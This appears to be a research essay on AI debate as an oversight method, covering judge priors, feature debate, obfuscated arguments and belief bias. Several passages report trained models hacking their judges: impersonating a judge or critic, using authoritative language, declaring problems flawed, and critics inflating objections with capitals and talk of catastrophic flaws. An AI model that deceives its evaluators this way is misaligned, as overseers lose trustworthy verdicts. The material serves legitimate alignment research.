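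Zhou and Wang each ran a control to test whether the judge was responsible. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's opinion and the truth hardly changed. Wang's smaller model gained little even when the answer key supplied the reward, and finished at 32%. The judges therefore seem to have caused the falls to 25% and 2%, but perhaps not the lack of progress under the strongest judge. Training tended to fool judges less if they started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge, with a wide margin of error (−0.94 to −0.14).

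In Zhou's experiments, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but wrong in their arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding does not explain their success. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers more often from the trained model than from the original. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, so the trained model was not just exploiting a weakness peculiar to one judge. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

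The clearest evidence comes from changing the order in which the judge works. Zhou asked one judge to recompute each answer and reject it if in doubt, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The same judge accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. It could solve 93% of the problems, so the errors came from looking at a plausible answer first. Writing its own answer first gave slightly worse results for a much weaker judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. This limits the method's use in debate, which is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

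Judge hacking did not appear everywhere. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, it occurred in three of five training runs. It also failed to appear on TruthfulQA, where one might expect common misconceptions to be ideal material. Zhou explains this with a simple identity:

share accepted − share correct = (share wrong × acceptance rate of wrong answers) − (share correct × rejection rate of correct answers)

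The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou's model answered 89% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, so the gap could be at most 11 points, and the judge was slightly too strict. This result is weak evidence of how convincing misconceptions can be. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always has to defend a false answer, so high accuracy would not limit the supply of false answers in the same way.

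### What an opponent changes

Zhou points out that these experiments resemble consultancy, because nobody tells the judge what is wrong with an answer. An opponent could.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this with best-of-n selection, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one the judge likes most. It is a cheap imitation of training, and a larger n stands for more of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model judged them. If a pool has N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom survives with probability

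(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers could strengthen the critic in the same way, by keeping the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion.

Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems made the chosen solutions more appealing to the judge but less accurate. On a set of visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a judge's preferences are sometimes a good guide to which answers are correct. Adding a critic stopped the decline in accuracy on programming problems. Adding a rebuttal from the solver improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal mathematical proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from letting the solver reason at greater length.

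Choosing the most damaging critique made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. If this result holds up, it would suggest that the judge benefits mainly from hearing some objection and that the critic need not search as hard as the solver. But the main analysis covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment considers the matter unsettled. The critic's efforts might start to matter once the solver has learned to get past ordinary objections. The experiment recorded only approval and accuracy, so it shows how often the judge erred but not how much of that error came from plausibility.

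Kenton and colleagues found a similar result in their 2026 training experiments on hard mathematics. When the solver trained alone against the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the reward rose more slowly, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was similar in both cases, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, while a solver rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic's main benefit was therefore stability, which matters a great deal when there is no answer key to show that training has gone on too long. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic, which may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

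Most of the tricks that Kenton and colleagues describe have little to do with making answers plausible. The solver trained alone began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. It skipped steps too, which the judge let pass, and this is closer to making an answer plausible. In the debate runs, the solver still took shortcuts but did not impersonate the judge or a critic.

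Showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, made judge hacking faster than showing one. Kenton and colleagues say that the judge chose between them on grounds other than correctness. In the debate runs, a critic that trained alongside the solver protected the judge, but a fixed critic worked no better than none. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an unoptimised critic was enough. Kenton and colleagues' solver had much longer to adapt, which may explain the difference.

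The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, and even then the critic resorted to capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms and the judge hacking grew worse. In both cases the critic needed only an objection that the judge would accept, not a plausible rival answer. When the critic calls a correct solution wrong, its objection is itself false, and the judge may accept it because it sounds right or only because it is emphatic.

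A critic also needs to know more than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested debates on code and logic problems, without training, and found that the critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement of whether it agreed. Kenton and colleagues found that a judge that could no longer reason step by step did better with a critic, and better still when the solver could also reply, although the critic often bluffed and misquoted the solution.

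Some evidence suggests that honesty can be the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but during training these solvers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching almost the same peak accuracy as the others. The researchers think being right was the easier way to earn a reward. This may depend on the subject, because a wrong answer in mathematics usually contains an error that a critic can point to. The researchers expect persuasive falsehoods to be much harder for a judge to detect in areas without a clear standard of truth.

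However, knowing the truth did not make a debater good at conveying it. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. A critic rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Stubbornness would fit a strong plausibility prior, but the experiment did not measure what the judge believed before it read the critique.

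## Why a debate that is too short falls back on the prior

A judge who understands every argument can still pick the false answer if the debate ends before the honest debater has shown enough to overcome the judge's prior.

### A debate in which every statement is true

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study the problem with a simple model, which they call feature debate. It resembles the experiment in which debaters revealed the pixels of a handwritten digit. A world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a claim, and it depends on some of the features. Both debaters know every feature. The debate has four steps:

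1. Both debaters state an answer at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, and chance decides who starts. In a debate of *N* rounds, each debater has *N* turns.
3. The judge forms a final belief, which is the average correct answer across all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely each world is.
4. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from this belief minus its own distance.

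Lying about a feature does not help a debater, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. The judge's prior matches how often each kind of world occurs, and the judge updates correctly on everything the debaters reveal. The judge's one weakness is treating these features as if they had turned up by chance, when the debaters chose them to win.

The payoff does not include the truth, so debaters do best by predicting what the judge will end up believing. If two debaters give different answers, the one with the higher answer wants the judge's final belief to be high, and the other wants it to be low. Perfect play leads to one final belief if the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and possibly to another if the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly these two beliefs and any answer between them. A debater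 who answers outside this range loses on average to one who answers inside it, even if the answer outside the range is true.

A debate of *N* rounds is long enough if the correct answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal them all without the other's help. With one more feature, the debate can fail. Suppose that *N* + 1 features are coin flips, and that the correct answer is 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. The judge's belief stays at ½ until the last flip is known, and neither debater has enough turns to reveal every flip. Both therefore answer ½, and both are wrong by ½ in every world. For some other questions, the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

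### Six features and four rounds

Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs more complex arguments than the other. For example, a claim might be true only if six features all hold, where each holds half the time. The judge then starts with a probability of (½)⁶, or 1/64, that the claim is true. If it is true, the honest debater can show one of the six features per round, while the dishonest debater reveals features unrelated to the claim.

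| Relevant features shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief in the claim | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

After four rounds the judge gives the true answer a 25% probability and picks the false one. A fifth round would produce a tie, and only a sixth would settle the question. The judge picks wrongly even though the prior of 1 in 64 matches how often such claims are true, both debaters told the truth, and every update was correct.

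If the claim had been false, the honest debater could have refuted it in one turn by showing a feature that fails. A judge could learn something from this by considering why the debaters chose their features. After four rounds, two corrections apply, and they have opposite effects.

The first goes against the claim. Whenever at least four of the six features hold, the claim's defender can choose four that do and show them to the judge. At least four hold in 22 of the 64 equally likely worlds, and the claim is true in only one of those 22, so seeing the four features justifies a belief of 1/22 in the claim, not 1/4.

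The second correction favours the claim, because an opponent who knew of a failing feature would have shown it. If the opponent would have done so with probability *c*, the odds that the claim is true are

1 / [21 × (1 − *c*)]

If *c*, the chance that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, is 99%, the judge should be 83% confident in the claim, but only 32% confident if *c* is 90%. The opponent's silence is enough to reverse the verdict only if *c* is above about 95%.

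The judge in feature debate makes neither correction. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can gain by allowing for the fact that debaters choose their evidence. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists on opposite sides for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 examples and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so a judge who only checks the examples cannot tell who has more.

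The politician can do better by announcing an arbitrary preference beforehand, such as one for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to satisfy it. One such rule ranks every possible set of four examples at random and favours whichever economist offers the higher-ranked set. The right economist can form 35,960 sets of four from 32 examples, while the wrong one can form only 70 from 8, so the wrong economist would win about 0.2% of the time. This works in principle but is impractical, because the politician would have to rank some 65 million sets.

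Unfair questions also come up in ordinary arguments. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (Tyre, 2022) gives the example of someone who argues that many people work hard for very little, so the law should guarantee them a fair wage. Tyre thinks this simple argument fails, but that a compelling rebuttal might take a slim textbook on supply and demand. Whether or not Tyre is right about minimum wages, the side with the longer explanation needs more time and gives its opponent more to attack.

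A commenter replied that this is good because an argument with more steps has more ways to be wrong. That justifies a low prior, and the six-part claim does deserve its 1/64, but the judge should still hear the parts after the fourth.

### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also make the honest debater's task longer. Kovařík and Carey model this by adding pairs of features to the question, each made up of an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Until a debater mentions them, they don't affect the judge's belief. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix.

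A single objection may take several turns to answer. Suppose that in the six-feature debate the dishonest debater can raise two objections, each of which takes three turns to answer. The honest debater now needs twelve turns instead of six. In a debate of eight rounds, it can answer both objections but then has time to show only two of the six features, which leaves the judge's probability at 1/16.

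Human debaters stalled too. In 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate tricky physics problems before judges who did not understand physics. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates, in short free-form messages, did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters would pretend not to understand a question to gain time, or would answer it with a question of their own.

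The team responded by making debaters divide their answers into smaller claims and argue about one disputed claim at a time. They also let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent that had not seen the later exchanges. These changes made it harder for debaters to stall by being vague.

Length may also help to explain why early experiments with people disagreed. Carro and colleagues note that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions from QuALITY, a reading test, when the judges had limited access to the text. Michael and colleagues later got good results with questions from the same test. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference partly to length, because their judges decided when each debate ended. But their judges could also question the debaters and could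 not read the story at all, which widened the gap in knowledge between judges and debaters. Because the experiments differed in all three ways, we cannot tell from comparing them how much length mattered.

### When the arguments add up

Independent arguments make the prior's effect easy to calculate, because each adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds. A debater with *N* turns uses its *N* strongest arguments, so Kovařík and Carey's result is:

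final log-odds = prior log-odds + *N* best arguments for − *N* best arguments against

Arguments that nobody has time to make don't affect the judge's decision. Suppose the true answer has ten arguments that each double its odds, while the false answer has two that each multiply its odds by eight. In base-2 log odds, each argument for the true answer is worth 1 and each argument for the false answer is worth 3. A debater who runs out of arguments makes irrelevant remarks.

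| Rounds | Belief in the true answer, starting at 20% | Belief in the true answer, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |

The honest debater needs six rounds to catch up with its opponent under the neutral judge, and eight under the sceptical judge, whose prior is against the true answer. For the sceptical judge, any debate shorter than six rounds is worse than no debate, because a short debate has room for all of the false answer's few strong arguments but only some of the true answer's many modest ones.

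If debaters begin with their strongest arguments, a judge can sometimes stop early without affecting the outcome. In a debate limited to six rounds, the sceptical judge has log-odds of −6 after two. The honest debater's arguments have been worth 1 each, so the remaining four cannot raise the total above −2. Stopping after two rounds saves time, but the judge gives the same wrong verdict it would have given after six.

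A short debate can be enough for some questions. Kovařík and Carey also consider a case where each feature is half as important as the one before, and debaters reveal the features one binary digit at a time. The judge then gets close to the correct answer long before seeing everything.

### A test for failing debates

Changing which debater speaks last can expose a bad debate even when nobody knows the correct answer. If the judge's final belief is 0.8 when one debater speaks last and 0.3 when the other does, at least one of these beliefs must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest treating a large last-mover advantage as a sign that the debate probably tracks the truth poorly.

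The extreme case is a variation on the coin-flip question. Suppose each feature has a one in a thousand chance of being 1, but all of them happen to be 1. With ten features still hidden, the judge is 99% sure that an even number of them are 1s, which would leave its current answer unchanged. When a debater reveals another 1, the judge becomes just as sure of the opposite answer. The same thing happens with every reveal, so the debater who speaks last wins.

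Real judges may show some of this effect. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier experiments suggested that judges favour the second speaker. In other debates, the first speaker may have the advantage because their framing shapes how the judge thinks about the question.

However, a debate can pass this test and still leave the judge with the wrong answer. The six-feature debate ends with the judge's belief in the claim at 25% whoever speaks last, although the claim is true. When the arguments are independent, the judge also ends at the same belief in either order, however many arguments remain unsaid. The test therefore does not detect debates in which an honest debater ran out of time to argue for a counterintuitive truth.

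### Judges who start with the wrong prior

All these failures can happen to a judge whose prior is correct. Kovařík and Carey discuss biased judges only briefly. They replace the true frequencies of worlds with distorted ones and calculate the payoffs from the resulting beliefs. They prove nothing about this case, but suggest studying how gracefully debate fails as the judge moves away from the ideal.

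They warn that failures they found in unlucky worlds, such as the judge who keeps changing sides, could become the norm. If features equal 1 only once in a thousand times, a world full of 1s almost never occurs. But if 1s are common and the judge wrongly believes they are rare, the judge will meet such worlds often.

In this model, a biased prior stops mattering once the judge has seen every relevant feature, provided the judge had not completely ruled out the true answer. Suppose a judge thinks that each of the six features holds a quarter of the time, when the true figure is half. After four rounds, this judge's belief that the claim is true is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the unbiased judge. After six rounds, both are certain that it is true. Independent arguments never remove the bias in this way, because a prior that is off by 2 on the log-odds scale leaves the final belief off by 2,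 although this matters less as the evidence grows.

Competition between debaters does not correct the bias either. Tyre compares debate to an efficient market in which customers expect a lollipop to give them three times as much pleasure as it does. Competition keeps the price down to the cost of production, but people still buy too many lollipops. Competing debaters likewise find the arguments that best persuade their judge, including any that work only because of the judge's errors.

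### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Feature debate is pessimistic in one respect, because its debaters can only reveal features one at a time, while real debaters can make larger claims. The honest debater in the six-feature example could claim that all six features hold and challenge the opponent to name one that does not. The judge would then have at most one feature to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on challenges of this kind to show that the judge needs to read little in debates about circuits, and they prove that the same is true for every question that debate can settle efficiently.

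But their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so an honest debater can always find the error in a false argument. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI reported that human debaters often could not. A dishonest debater can build what the team called an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which both sides know there must be a mistake but neither can say where.

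Their recipe for building one uses only elementary logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides consider about 50% likely, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then supports each assertion with two more of the same kind, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. There are now four assertions, and after ten steps there are 1,024, still with only one false.

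The honest debater knows that F is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 assertions at random and finds them all true, the likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is 1,024/1,004, or about 1.02, so the verdict depends on the prior.

The judge cannot reject every long argument that draws this complaint, because an honest argument can be equally long and a dishonest opponent would make the same complaint about it.

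Sometimes the honest debater can explain why the flaw is hard to find. For example, a number with hundreds of digits may be the product of two large secret primes. A quick test can prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime by asserting that it has no factor below some value and none above. The honest debater does not know which assertion is false, but may persuade the judge that finding factors is extremely hard, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the number is prime. The team saw no such explanation in its physics debates. It believed it could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every physics question it had been studying, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

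Obfuscation differs from running out of rounds because the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. In the six-feature debate, it knows exactly what to show and needs two more turns. Against the obfuscated argument, it would have to check 512 assertions for an even chance of finding the false one. The judge also learns little from an opponent's silence. When debaters know all the features, an opponent who names no flaw probably has none to name, but here an honest opponent names none because it hasn't found the false assertion. Twenty random checks would expose that assertion only 2% of the time, far below the 95% needed for silence to overturn the verdict in the earlier example.

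How easily an opponent can find a flaw depends on how much the conclusion relies on each step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI named Alice that defends a claim by saying most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the claim, but most do not. Then about a quarter of the papers Alice counts as support must be misreported. Twenty random checks would almost certainly expose the lie, and 20 checks that found no error would favour Alice by about 300 to 1. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to change the conclusion. Twenty checks that found no error would then favour Alice by only 1.7 to 1, and the opponent would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

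Li and colleagues propose a rule under which Alice loses if the opponent shows that the argument is this fragile. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) had already dealt with obfuscation for the same class of questions, but with weaker guarantees. Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does.

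Even so, finding the flaw can take a lot of work. Suppose each claim rests on 99 others, the opponent has a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at each level, and the argument is five levels deep. The chance of picking a false claim at every level is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so the opponent needs about a thousand attempts, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box, meaning that it can obtain them but uses no information about how people arrive at them.

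Their rule also makes an honest debater lose when the true answer can be supported only by a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters.

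## When the prior is counted more than once

Extra rounds help an honest debater only if the judge gives each argument the weight it deserves. A judge who finds an answer hard to believe may also find the arguments for it weak. The prior then affects the verdict twice, through the starting odds and through how the judge weighs the evidence.

### What double counting costs

Suppose the judge's prior odds are 4:1 in favour of the false answer, and the honest debater's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the true one. The odds on the truth should then be

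1/4 × 10 = 2.5, or a probability of 71%

Now suppose the judge finds the evidence unconvincing because its conclusion seems four times less likely than the rival, and marks it down by a factor of 4:

1/4 × 10/4 = 0.625, or a probability of 38%

The prior does not belong in the second factor, the likelihood ratio, because each half of that ratio is the probability of the evidence assuming one of the answers is true. The judge can go wrong by counting only part of the prior again, since discounting the evidence by any factor above 2.5 reverses this verdict.

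Counting the prior twice can make a debate worthless. Suppose the 4:1 prior is calibrated, and every debate ends with an indication that points to the truth ten times out of eleven. A correct judge follows the indication every time and is right 91% of the time. A judge who counts the prior twice would need a likelihood ratio above 16 to accept the less plausible answer, but the indication provides a ratio of only 10. This judge therefore always picks the more plausible answer and is right 80% of the time, the same as with no debate.

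The damage is greater if the judge discounts each argument separately. In the table below, the true answer starts at a probability of 20% and each argument for it has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Arguments heard | Prior counted once | Prior counted again at the end | Prior counted again for each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 69% | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 4 | 95% | 84% | 7% |

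In the last column, the judge treats an argument worth 3:1 for the truth as if it were worth 3:4, so each such argument from the honest debater lowers the judge's odds on the truth. The judge also treats an irrelevant remark from the dishonest debater as if it were worth 4:1 in that debater's favour. More rounds would have let the honest debater win the six-feature debate, but here they reduce its chances.

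### How belief affects the reading of an argument

Logic problems are a clean test of belief bias because whether a conclusion follows does not depend on whether it is true. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students to assume that a set of statements was true and judge whether a conclusion followed from them. Most of the problems were set in a short passage. One valid argument was that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. An invalid argument used the same premises to reach the more believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of argument.

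| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 64 students | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 32 students, stricter instructions | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In each experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones, though the difference was small in the second experiment. The bias remained large even when stricter instructions told students to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically.

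Students did use logic, mostly when they disagreed with the conclusion. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the reasoning only when they disagree. In the second experiment, 29 students accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion and explained why, and 24 of them cited both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it cited both. Attention to the premises may have protected the first group from the bias, or they may have reached their answer in some other way and cited the premises afterwards to justify it.

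*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found the same uneven scrutiny outside formal logic. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. A judge may fairly count any real flaw found this way. But a judge who searches one side's case harder will find more flaws in it, even if both cases have equally many.

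In the best-known experiment on real controversies, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept agreeable evidence at face value and criticise the rest. Both groups also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original view.

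Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people and got very similar ratings, with gaps of 4.1 and 2.2 points, but they interpret the results differently. The original experiment had no control group and asked people to report how much their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after has found that the two sides moved apart. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that mixed evidence only occasionally makes people more extreme. Most people therefore seem to discount unwelcome evidence without reversing its direction, which makes the last column of the earlier table an extreme case.

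In a study published in *Cognition*, Deans-Browne and Singmann compared how much belief and argument quality affect people's ratings of arguments. As Hedrih (2025) explains in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, they asked participants how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate an argument about each. Good arguments offered relevant statistics or causes, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated good arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. Whether they stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference.

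Related experiments found smaller gaps between the effects of belief and argument quality, using a six-point scale. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among 152 people, moving from complete disbelief to complete belief changed a rating by 1.95 points, while moving from an appeal to authority to a good argument changed it by 1.45. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports effects of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality among 112 people. These ratios depend on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, and they compare the full range of belief with a single step in quality, so "three times" is not a general constant.

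Arguments that contained evidence for both sides gave a more telling result. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote left-leaning and right-leaning versions with almost the same sentences, but changed the order and the conclusion. People on each side preferred the version whose conclusion they agreed with. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, also found that British adults rated identical arguments about immigration according to their existing attitudes.

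In both follow-up experiments, belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. Double counting would have this effect on the log-odds scale, where adding the prior a second time shifts every total by a constant. However, the participants rated arguments and did not report their beliefs afterwards. Someone can call an argument poor and still give it the right weight in a verdict, so these experiments are clearer evidence that the conditions for double counting were present than that participants double counted.

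Replacing the human judge with a language model would not remove the problem. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* compares models with people on syllogisms and other problems and finds that believable content sways both.

### When an implausible claim should reduce trust

Some of this distrust is reasonable. A claim is evidence about the speaker as well as the subject, and a source that says unlikely things is probably less reliable than one that does not. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford (2007) in which prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tested a related model on appeals to expert opinion. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues report that people in that study weighed an expert's trustworthiness and expertise broadly as the model prescribes.

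Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, offer a simple way to calculate the effect. A reliable source reports the truth. An unreliable source makes a given claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. If the judge gives the claim a prior probability *h* and the source a probability *r* of being reliable, then after hearing the claim

P(reliable | claim) = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

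Trust rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller. The weight of the claim itself is

likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

The prior *h* does not appear in this second formula. In the table below, the judge starts with 50% trust in the source, and an unreliable source would make the claim half the time. The last column shows how much weight the judge should give the source's next claim if it is about something unrelated.

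| Prior for the claim | Trust after hearing it | Probability of the claim after hearing it | Likelihood ratio of the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 62% | 92% | 4.2 |

The judge is right to trust the source less after an implausible claim, but only on other matters. The claim had a likelihood ratio of 3 in every row. A judge who lowers trust to 29% and then uses that figure to reassess the same claim would give it a ratio of 1.8 and a probability of 31%, instead of the correct 43%. Trust fell because the claim's prior was low, so using the lower trust against the claim counts that prior twice.

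Lord and colleagues made almost the same distinction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) reports that they thought it reasonable to suspect the methods of a study with a surprising result, much as one would doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer. But they objected to people then using the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

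### When fair judges move apart

Jern and colleagues go further and argue that two people can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. This can happen when the evidence depends on something besides which hypothesis is true, and the two people disagree about that other thing. If the evidence depended only on which hypothesis is true, and they agreed how, they would share a likelihood ratio and their beliefs would move in the same direction.

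In one of their examples, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% likely that most experts think it does not. Bob holds the opposite view on both points. They agree that studies are usually right when the experts are right, and that researchers' biases make a study no better than a coin toss when the experts are wrong. They then read two studies with conflicting results. Such a conflict is more likely if studies are coin tosses, so it is evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, her belief in it rises to 88%. Bob's falls from 20% to 12% by the same reasoning, and neither of them has counted anything twice.

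Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results don't rule out that Lord's participants reasoned like this. They tested the idea with an invented medical case in which a patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. One test result indicated the most common disease in the likelier class, and the other indicated the rarest disease in the other class. The second result was probably an error, so people should have become more confident in the likelier class. When the researchers first asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose results indicated only the class.

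Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated this with 314 people and found a similar difference, 45% against 31%. But average confidence changed by almost the same amount as in the control group, whereas an ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65% to 83%. People in this task made too little use of their priors. So people do not always double count their priors, and they may do it less often when they have no stake in the answer.

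Background beliefs can make some polarisation rational, but Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that on standard Bayesian assumptions it is irrational to polarise *predictably*, whatever those beliefs are. (Dorst has to drop those assumptions to argue that predictable polarisation can be rational.) A judge who expects to be more confident in the plausible answer after the debate, whatever the debaters say, should be more confident already.

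This suggests a way to check judges without knowing the correct answers. In the earlier example with a ratio of 10, a correct judge's belief in the plausible answer ends at 98% or 29%, depending on the indication, and averages 80% across many debates. The judge who counts the prior twice ends at 99% or 62%, for an average of 90%. A steady upward drift like this is a warning sign but not proof, because a judge who started out too cautious would also drift upwards, for good reason.

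### How speakers exploit the inference

If listeners trust people who say plausible things, a speaker who wants to be trusted has a reason to say them. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) model this in *Media Bias and Reputation* with news outlets that have no political preferences and readers who update rationally. The outlets still slant their reports toward what readers already believe, to look accurate.

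In a simplified version with invented numbers, readers think A is 80% likely and B 20%. Half of all outlets are excellent and always discover the truth, and the other half are ordinary, with evidence that is right 70% of the time. If every outlet reports what it finds, one that reports A is 56% likely to be excellent, compared with 34% for one that reports B. An ordinary outlet with evidence for B can therefore improve its reputation by reporting A.

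The slant limits itself, at least when readers understand it, because if ordinary outlets never reported B, a report of B would prove that an outlet was excellent. The two reports are equally good for an outlet's reputation when ordinary outlets suppress about 47% of their findings for B. A report of A then has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, down from 5.7 under honest reporting, and a report of B has one of 8.7. A reader who knew this would give more weight to the unwelcome report, while a reader who took each report at face value would give it less.

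Gentzkow and Shapiro find that news outlets slant less when readers later get independent evidence of what was true, and that competition can also reduce slant. The opponent in a debate provides competition, but the judge usually doesn't learn the right answer afterward. The opponent can replace that feedback only by producing something the judge can check.

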